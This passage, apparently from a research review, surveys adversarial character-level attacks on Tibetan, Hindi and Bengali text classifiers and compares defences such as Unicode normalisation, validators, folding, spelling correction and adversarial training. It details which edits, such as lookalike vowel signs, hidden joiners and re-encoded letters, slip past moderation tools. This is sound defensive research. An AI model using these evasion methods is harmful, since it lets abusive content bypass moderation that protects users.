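TSCheater caused the largest fall on two of the eight classifiers, and TSTricker on the other six. TSCheater's advantage was with human readers. In the researchers' collection of altered texts that people had accepted, TSCheater supplied 226 of the 345 texts for one task and 151 of the 248 for the other, or 64% overall. This is its share of the accepted texts, and the proportion of its own texts that people accepted could be much lower.

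According to Cao and colleagues, a program first screened candidates for the collection, removing every text in which the number of edited characters exceeded a tenth of the text's length. Three people then scored each remaining text from 1 to 5, and a text was included only if all three gave it a 4 or a 5. The first step probably helped TSCheater, because replacing a syllable with a lookalike often takes fewer edits than replacing it with an unrelated one. TSAttacker averaged between five and eight edits per text, so its typical text would have needed at least 50 characters to pass the first step.

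The scale also mixes two of the three standards. A text could score 5 either because people saw no change after five seconds of careful observation or because they saw a change but found the meaning intact. A nearly invisible swap that produced a different word could therefore score as well as an obvious synonym.

According to Cao and colleagues, about 90% of the automatically generated texts in an earlier English project either changed the meaning or left the annotators divided, and they reached the same conclusion for Tibetan. Ghosh and colleagues' evaluators gave the right label to at least 80% of the sentences with phonetic or orthographic changes, but this test was less strict than the Tibetan one. Two of three people had to choose the right one of two labels, while in the Tibetan test all three annotators had to find the text almost unchanged.

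The accepted texts also affected models they were not designed for. Cao and colleagues generated them by attacking Tibetan-BERT. Three versions of another model, CINO, classified only 56–57% of them correctly, though they would have made some of these errors on unaltered text too.

*TSCheater* suggests that the method would transfer to Devanagari but does not test it there. A program for Hindi would first have to choose its units. Tibetan writers mark the end of a syllable with a dot, whereas in Devanagari the program would have to find the aksharas itself. It would also choose different edits from those people often make:

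- में ("in") and मैं ("I") would score high, because they differ by one small stroke.
- दि and दी would probably score much lower, because the vowel sign moves from the left of the letter to the right, even though people often confuse the two in writing.
- ह्न and न्ह would probably score low too, although many readers accept चिन्ह.
- The two encodings of ढ़ would score exactly 1 if the font draws them alike.

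The highest-scoring visible edits could easily be ones that change the meaning, as with में and मैं.

### How Hindi readers process changed vowel signs

Psychologists have studied how people recognise Hindi words with altered letters and vowel signs, mostly to learn how reading works. A common method is the lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters (the target) and press a key to show whether it is a real word. In masked priming, another string (the prime) appears for about 50 milliseconds just before the target. If the prime speeds up the response, it presumably resembled the target closely enough to help the reader recognise it.

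*Is There Flexibility in Letter-Position Encoding in Hindi?* (Kumar, Khare and Verma, 2024) tested 64 native speakers on 180 four-letter Hindi words, each with at most one vowel sign. Changes to the words affected letters, vowel signs or both.

| String flashed first | Example for सहोदर ("sibling") | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | सहोदर | 834 ms |
| Swapped marks or letters | सहदोर | 835 ms |
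| Replaced marks or letters | सपनुर | 859 ms |

सहदोर is सहोदर with the sign for o moved from ह to द. Swapped strings like this helped readers as much as the word itself, while replaced strings left them about 25 ms slower. The pattern was similar when only vowel signs changed, with averages of roughly 853 ms for replaced strings and 828 and 822 ms for the other two conditions. In a second experiment, 62 other people judged whether two strings were the same, and they averaged 672 ms for replaced strings and 660 and 661 ms for the other two.

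Rimzhim, Johri and colleagues (2021), in *Transposition Effects in an Aksharic Writing System*, found a related effect without flashed strings. In three experiments, native speakers were slower and less accurate at rejecting non-words made by swapping a real word's consonants or vowel signs than non-words made by replacing them. This is closer to reading a misspelled post, because people had the altered word in front of them and sometimes took it for a real one.

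Both studies suggest that text is easier to read after swaps than after substitutions. Most of the attacks by Ghosh and colleagues used substitutions, so moving marks around instead might produce more readable text. It is unclear how far readers can tolerate swaps, but Rao, Soni and Singh (2012), in *The case of the neglected alphasyllabary*, found that this tolerance depends on how a Hindi word divides into meaningful parts, such as a root and an ending.

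Wrong vowel signs seem to slow readers more than missing ones. In *Not only Letters (Aksharas) But Diacritics (Maatraas) Also Incur Processing Costs*, Naaz, Mishra and colleagues tested 35 people on 316 words with one to four vowel signs. Before कुमुदिनी ("water lily"), people saw the word itself, the word without its signs (कमदन), or the word with every sign changed (केमादोना). Removing the signs slowed responses by about 3%, and changing them added almost another 3%. Attackers usually change only one sign per word, so their edits probably have a smaller effect.

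The evidence conflicts on whether readers tolerate a vowel sign in the wrong place. Shahba, Khare and Verma, in *Can Different Letter Position Coding Theories Apply to One Language?*, tested 69 people on 305 words. In some of the flashed strings they replaced two consonants, and in others they replaced one and moved the other to the wrong position. Readers responded faster after the second kind, so a misplaced consonant still helped somewhat. The equivalent test with vowel signs showed no such benefit, which suggests that readers tie vowel signs more strictly to their positions. Kumar, Khare and Verma (2025), in *Existing Models May Not be Able to Explain Letter-Position Encoding in Hindi*, tested 66 people with six kinds of flashed string, and none of the three types of theory they compared satisfactorily explained the results.

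These experiments measure differences of a few hundredths of a second in recognising single words. A string that helps recognition when it appears for 50 ms may still look plainly wrong to a reader with more time. The published examples contain no conjuncts, so they give little idea of how readers would handle चिन्ह or a missing virama.

Vaid and Gupta (2002), in *Exploring Word Recognition in a Semi-Alphabetic Script*, included conjuncts, but only in correctly spelled words. They asked 40 adults to read 24 words aloud. The adults took 287 ms on average to start saying words like मस्जिद (masjid, "mosque"), where the short i is written before the conjunct but pronounced after it, compared with 243–249 ms for words whose vowels are written in spoken order. Ten children misread a third of words like मस्जिद, typically with errors like "masijad". Vaid and Gupta note that the conjuncts themselves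 could explain some of the delay.

Twenty other adults wrote the same 24 words from dictation and made mistakes in 9.8% of them. The mistakes by adults and children included wrong vowel lengths and missing or added half consonants, so readers already see some of the attackers' edits in ordinary writing. Some edits might even make a word easier to read. For example, deleting the virama from मस्जिद gives मसजिद, where the sign for short i sits directly beside the ज it follows in speech, but Vaid and Gupta did not test that spelling.

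## What each defence removes and what it damages

The simplest defence is to convert text to NFC or NFD, both when training a classifier and when using it. The classifier then receives the same code points for बाढ़ ("flood") whether the writer stored ढ़ as one code point or two. This removes every re-encoding without harming legitimate text, which no other way of cleaning text can guarantee.

NFC does not change lookalike sequences, added joiners or visible misspellings. Ghosh and colleagues used only visible changes, so normalisation would not have prevented the losses they measured. More protection requires rules that go beyond Unicode's definition of equivalence, and those rules can introduce errors.

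### Rules for particular scripts

The Indic NLP Library is a widely used set of programs for South Asian languages. Kunchukuttan's *Source code for indicnlp.normalize.indic_normalize* gives its cleaning rules for each script. Some rules do what NFC already does, such as splitting ढ़ into a letter and a nukta or joining the two halves of the Bengali sign ো. Others make changes that NFC would not, such as replacing ਅ plus a long a sign with the single letter ਆ in Punjabi text. The library has a similar rule for Odia but none for Devanagari or Bengali, so a Hindi writer can still disguise आ as अ plus a long a sign.

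Lucene, the Apache Software Foundation's search library, has a normaliser for Indian scripts that may do better here. The foundation says the normaliser works partly from "graphical decompositions", which are lists of letters that look like another letter plus a sign.

The Indic NLP Library does not run NFC, and it misses some re-encodings, such as a virama typed before a nukta. One Odia rule also replaces the two halves of the ai sign with U+0B58 instead of the correct U+0B48. Running NFC first avoids both problems.

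The order of the steps can also let a disguised letter through. For Punjabi, the library repairs vowel letters before it deletes joiners, so if an attacker puts a joiner between ਅ and the long a sign, the vowel rule finds no match. The library then deletes the joiner and leaves the disguised letter in place. Running the program twice would fix this.

The library replaces each zero-width space with an ordinary space, so if an attacker hides one inside a banned word, the library splits the word in two instead of restoring it.

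### What happens when a program deletes joiners

The library deletes every joiner and non-joiner, which removes any that an attacker has added, but some correct spellings depend on them. The Malayalam rules convert the old joiner spellings to newer code points before the deletion, but the Marathi rules have no such step.

| Step | Malayalam അവൻ ("he") | Marathi दऱ्या ("valleys") |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoding, with a joiner | U+0D05 U+0D35 U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D | U+0926 U+0930 U+094D U+200D U+092F U+093E |
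| Convert old spellings | U+0D05 U+0D35 U+0D7B | no rule, so no change |
| Delete joiners | no joiner left to delete | U+0926 U+0930 U+094D U+092F U+093E |
| Result | അവൻ, the same word | दर्या ("sea") |

The old encoding of Bengali উৎসব ("festival") also loses its joiner, because the library has no rule that converts the sequence to ৎ.

*Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System for Indic to Indic Languages* (Das, Panda and colleagues, 2023) used the library to clean text in 11 Indian languages. The paper justifies deleting joiners and similar characters by saying that they "do not hold any linguistic value". That is nearly true of Hindi, but not of Marathi, Malayalam or Bengali, which are among the 11.

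Nisfer and colleagues' grapheme-kit library (July 2026) applies NFC and then separate rules for Tamil and Sinhala, mainly to correct vowel signs in the wrong order. It deletes joiners from Tamil but keeps them in Sinhala, where the conjunct in ශ්‍රී (śrī) needs one. Nisfer and colleagues did not test whether this cleaning protects a classifier.

### A test with random damage

Ansary, Adib and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Unicode Normalization and Grapheme Parsing of Indic Languages*, using their own, stricter normaliser. The normaliser removes viramas that have nothing to join and deletes doubled vowel signs. In Bengali, it also replaces ব plus a nukta with র, whereas NFC leaves that pair unchanged.

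One model was trained to find names in Bengali sentences and another to classify the sentiment of Hindi sentences. The test sentences were then damaged at random by breaking up dotted letters and vowel signs and by inserting stray viramas and vowel signs. Each word was damaged once, twice or five times.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. A perfect score is 1. Each normaliser also cleaned the training text for its own two columns.

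| Task and rounds of damage | Indic NLP Library, before cleaning | After cleaning | Ansary's normaliser, before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali names, 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Bengali names, 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Bengali names, 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Hindi sentiment, 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Hindi sentiment, 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
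| Hindi sentiment, 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Scores on undamaged text were 0.90 to 0.91 for Bengali names and 0.78 for Hindi sentiment, so the new normaliser recovered nearly all of the loss. The same researchers chose the damage and wrote the rules that repair it, which makes this result less impressive. The Indic NLP Library did badly mostly because it has no rules for stray viramas or for ব plus a nukta. The damage was also random, whereas an attacker would look for a change that the rules miss.

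The experiment gives some support to cleaning the training text and the input in the same way. When Ansary and colleagues cleaned the undamaged test sentences but not the training sentences, the Bengali score fell from 0.91 to 0.89 with either normaliser. Cleaning both brought it back to 0.90 or 0.91, though all these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The stricter rules also do more damage to legitimate text. Deleting doubled vowel signs turns নাাা, a drawn-out "no", into plain না. The normaliser removes viramas that it treats as unwanted at the end of Bengali words. A similar rule for Hindi would misspell पश्चात् ("after"), and the Bureau of Indian Standards allows a final virama because some words from Sanskrit need one.

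A normaliser can also repair text incorrectly. Its stated rule is to delete any vowel sign that follows a vowel letter. Unless another rule acts first, an আ disguised as অ plus a long a sign would become অ, and the classifier would still receive the wrong letter.

Irregular text is common even without an attack. Ansary and colleagues' normaliser changed 12.8% of the distinct Bengali words and 8.9% of the distinct Devanagari words in a large collection of web text. The Bengali figure probably includes many valid words, because the normaliser stores dotted letters as single code points, while NFC splits them. A developer can choose either form, but running NFC after this normaliser will split those letters again.

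### Checking text against a list

A validator checks whether a text uses only permitted characters or sequences. Miśra proposes building one for each language from IS 16350, an Indian standard that lists the code points for each script and the keyboard layout for each language. A Hindi validator would reject सुरॆंद्र (the name Surendra) because it contains the short e sign U+0946, which Hindi does not use.

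This would also catch some characters from other scripts. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Hindi, includes an attack that replaces the र in भारत ("India") with a Latin r. Hindi posts often contain whole English words, so a validator would have to flag Latin letters only when they appear inside Devanagari words.

A list of characters cannot catch अ plus a long a sign, since ordinary Hindi uses both code points. For that, the program needs rules about sequences. The Bureau's 2025 draft for Hindi lists 25 kinds of invalid sequence, including these:

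| Invalid sequence | Change it would catch | Legitimate text it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| vowel letter, then vowel sign | अ plus long a sign, for आ | अी, a minority spelling of ई |
| two vowel signs | a hidden second e sign in से ("from") | क्यााा, a drawn-out "what" |
| vowel letter, then nukta | a stray dot under ऊ | अ़ली (Ali) |
| virama, then vowel sign | ग, virama and long a sign, for ग | none in ordinary Hindi |
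| consonant, then non-joiner | a hidden non-joiner in करवट ("turning over") | none in ordinary Hindi |

The draft's list of characters also leaves out ळ, which Marathi uses, so a Hindi post that spells Tilak the Marathi way, टिळक, would fail the check.

Like the domain-name rules, these rules accept a joiner after a virama. They also accept both encodings of ड़, but they reject a virama followed by a nukta, which NFC would put in the right order. A developer should normalise before validating, or the program will flag text that is correct under Unicode.

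Most visible misspellings pass. दीन, चिन्ह and हिनदी are all properly formed sequences, and a validator does not know which word the writer meant.

Rejecting text that fails validation would block people who write क्यााा, and letting it skip the classifier would give attackers an easy way to avoid detection. It is probably safer for the platform to repair a sequence when only one reading is plausible and to classify the rest as written.

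### Treating spelling variants as the same

Folding converts several spellings to one. If g is the folding program, it defeats a change from x to x′ whenever

g(x) = g(x′)

NFC works like folding, except that the Unicode standard defines which texts count as the same. Developers choose their own folding rules and can easily merge texts that should stay distinct.

| Folding rule | Change it undoes | Different words it merges |
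|---|---|---|
| Delete nuktas | सड़क → सडक ("road") | राज़ ("secret") and राज ("rule") |
| Shorten long i and long u signs | हिन्दी → हिन्दि | दिन ("day") and दीन ("poor") |
| Turn chandrabindu into anusvara | चाँद → चांद ("moon") | हँस ("laugh") and हंस ("swan") |
| Delete viramas | हिन्दी → हिनदी | कर्म ("deed") and करम ("kindness") |

Search engines already use some of these defences. Alachisoft's *Class HindiNormalizer* documents a program that removes joiners inside words and turns both the chandrabindu and a half न into an anusvara, so that हिन्दी matches हिंदी. The program also turns जन्म ("birth") into the misspelling जंम, but the word still matches if the search engine changes the query and the stored page in the same way.

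Merging two words does little harm in search, because a user can ignore a wrong result, but a classifier may mislabel a post if nukta deletion has merged राज़ with राज. Kunchukuttan leaves nukta deletion off by default and offers two versions of the anusvara rule. The strict version replaces a half nasal with anusvara only before a consonant of its own class, so it leaves जन्म unchanged, while the relaxed version replaces every half nasal.

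Folding also causes problems for a model trained on ordinary Hindi. If the program shortens long vowels and deletes viramas, हिन्दी reaches the model as हिनदि, a form that is rare in its training data. The developer would have to retrain the model on folded text. The developer can instead fold text only when matching it against a list of banned words, then give the original post to the classifier or a moderator. This preserves the spelling distinctions for the classifier and stops attackers from getting past the list by dropping a dot.

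### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector tries to recover the intended word instead of merging all the possibilities. In one standard method, the program considers each word w that the writer might have meant by the typed string s, and picks the one with the highest value of

P(w) × P(s | w)

P(w) is the probability of the word, and P(s | w) is the probability that someone who means w will type s.

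A writer who types पहले दीन probably meant पहले दिन ("first day"). Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who mean दिन type दीन 1% of the time, and people who mean दीन type it correctly 95% of the time.

| | दिन | दीन |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in Hindi generally | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| Score without context | 0.00002 | 0.0000475 |
| Probability after पहले | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| Score with context | 0.0002 | 0.0000095 |

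The corrector leaves दीन unchanged without context, but favours दिन by about 21 to 1 when context is included. A corrector that checks each word separately will therefore miss many of the vowel-sign changes that produce another real word.

Spelling correction can also damage text that was right. A Hindi corrector may change the Marathi word घोडा ("horse") to घोड़ा, or replace an unusual surname with a common one. A corrector whose dictionary leaves out offensive words may turn a misspelled insult into a harmless word, hiding the insult from the moderation classifier.

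Attackers can also choose errors that honest writers rarely make. The corrector will then give the intended word a low P(s | w), even if a human reader recognises it at once.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier and leaves the input as it is. The developer attacks a model, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and trains the model on them.

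*destroR* tests this on Bengali sentiment analysis with five models, four datasets and five attacks. One attack rewrites sentences with a paraphrasing model, and another translates them into English and back. The other three replace words; one is new, and two are the existing methods TextFooler and BAE.

The figures are attack success rates, the percentage of originally correct answers that an attack changed. The researchers published undefended rates for only one BanglaBERT model, which they attacked with two sets of texts. The BanglaBERT figures after training are averages over four datasets and three kinds of training. The last column covers all five models after training on every kind of attack.

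| Attack | One BanglaBERT model, undefended | BanglaBERT after training | Five models after training on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12.8–13.4 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Translation into English and back | 13.9–17.8 | 23.4 | 20.7 |
| Word swap | 25.6–30.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TextFooler | not reported | 37.4 | 30.9 |
| BAE | not reported | 58.6 | 51.7 |

The first two attacks succeeded more often against the trained BanglaBERT models than against the undefended one. The trained and undefended models were tested on different texts, so these results neither prove that training made the models weaker nor show how much it helped. The researchers say a matched test of undefended models is under way.

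Training on all the attacks worked better than training on one kind. BAE still changed 51.7% of the correct answers from the model trained on all the attacks, compared with 56.2% from the model trained on paraphrases alone. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

BAE succeeded least often against MuRIL, at 40.2%, compared with 50.5–64.2% for the other models. The researchers credit MuRIL's broader vocabulary of word pieces, but they did not test that explanation. The ranking does not carry over to changed marks, so a model that handles replaced words well may still handle a wrong vowel sign badly. BAE succeeded more often against IndicBERTv2 than against MuRIL, but IndicBERTv2 kept more of its accuracy than MuRIL under Ghosh and colleagues' attacks.

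None of the five attacks targets vowel signs, viramas or nuktas, so this training may give little protection against such changes. A developer could use Ghosh and colleagues' program to produce suitable training texts. But a model trained to treat दिन and दीन the same may also become less sensitive to real differences, such as that between काम ("work") and कम ("less").

Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025), in *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, used a cheaper form of adversarial training to classify hate speech in Bengali YouTube comments. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method shifts those numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error:

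Δ = ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the model's error on text x with correct label y, ∇J is the direction in which that error grows, and ε is the size of the shift, here 0.1. The model then trains on the average of its errors on the original and shifted texts. The method calculates ∇J only once per text, so it added 10–15% to the training time.

The gains on ordinary test comments were mostly small. BanglaBERT's score for identifying the type of hate speech rose from 72.05% to 72.17%, a difference of about 12 of the 10,200 comments. Adding a text normaliser brought it to 72.33%. For identifying the target, XLM-R's score rose by 5.2 points, but MuRIL's fell by 0.5.

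Hoque and colleagues say that the shifts simulate typing errors, but they did not test the models on attacked text. The shifts are also a doubtful simulation of changed marks, because shifting the numbers for हिन्दी keeps the same token, while deleting its virama can replace that token with several others.

*BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hindi has received relatively little attention in security research. Its defence addresses tampering with training data, which is a different problem from altered posts sent to a finished classifier.

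### Models that read bytes or pictures

A developer could also use a byte-level model. It still receives most of a word's bytes unchanged after a small edit, but it needs NFC normalization as much as other models do.

A model that reads images of text should receive identical input for two encodings of ढ़, for आ and its lookalike sequence, and for text with or without a joiner that does not alter the shape, provided the software draws each pair alike. This would remove the invisible changes without rules for each script and without merging दऱ्या and दर्या. The developer would have to choose the font and rendering software carefully, because a change that is invisible on a reader's phone might produce a dotted circle in the classifier's image.

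Rendering text as images would not solve visible misspellings. A model that learns to ignore the stroke separating में ("in") from मैं ("I") will confuse real words. These predictions are based on how the models work, and a developer would need to test them on Indic text before relying on them.

### Changes and defences compared

The entries for spelling correction and for byte-level and picture-based models are expectations, not test results.

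| Defence | Re-encoded ढ़ | अ plus long a sign, for आ | Added joiner | Visible misspelling | Legitimate text at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC or NFD in training and use | removes | leaves | leaves | leaves | none |
| Indic NLP Library, default settings | removes | leaves; repairs the equivalent in Punjabi and Odia | removes | leaves | Marathi and Bengali spellings with joiners |
| The Bureau's Hindi rules | accepts both versions | flags | flags, except after a virama | mostly accepts | क्यााा, अ़ली, Marathi names |
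| Folding | needs NFC first | needs an extra rule | removes, if the rules include joiners | removes the chosen variants | pairs such as राज़ and राज |
| Spelling correction | needs NFC first | may correct | may correct | corrects some | names, slang, other languages |
| Adversarial training in *destroR* | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Byte-level model | leaves | leaves | leaves | may soften the effect | none |
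| Picture-based model | removes, if drawn alike | removes, if drawn alike | removes, if drawn alike | leaves | none |
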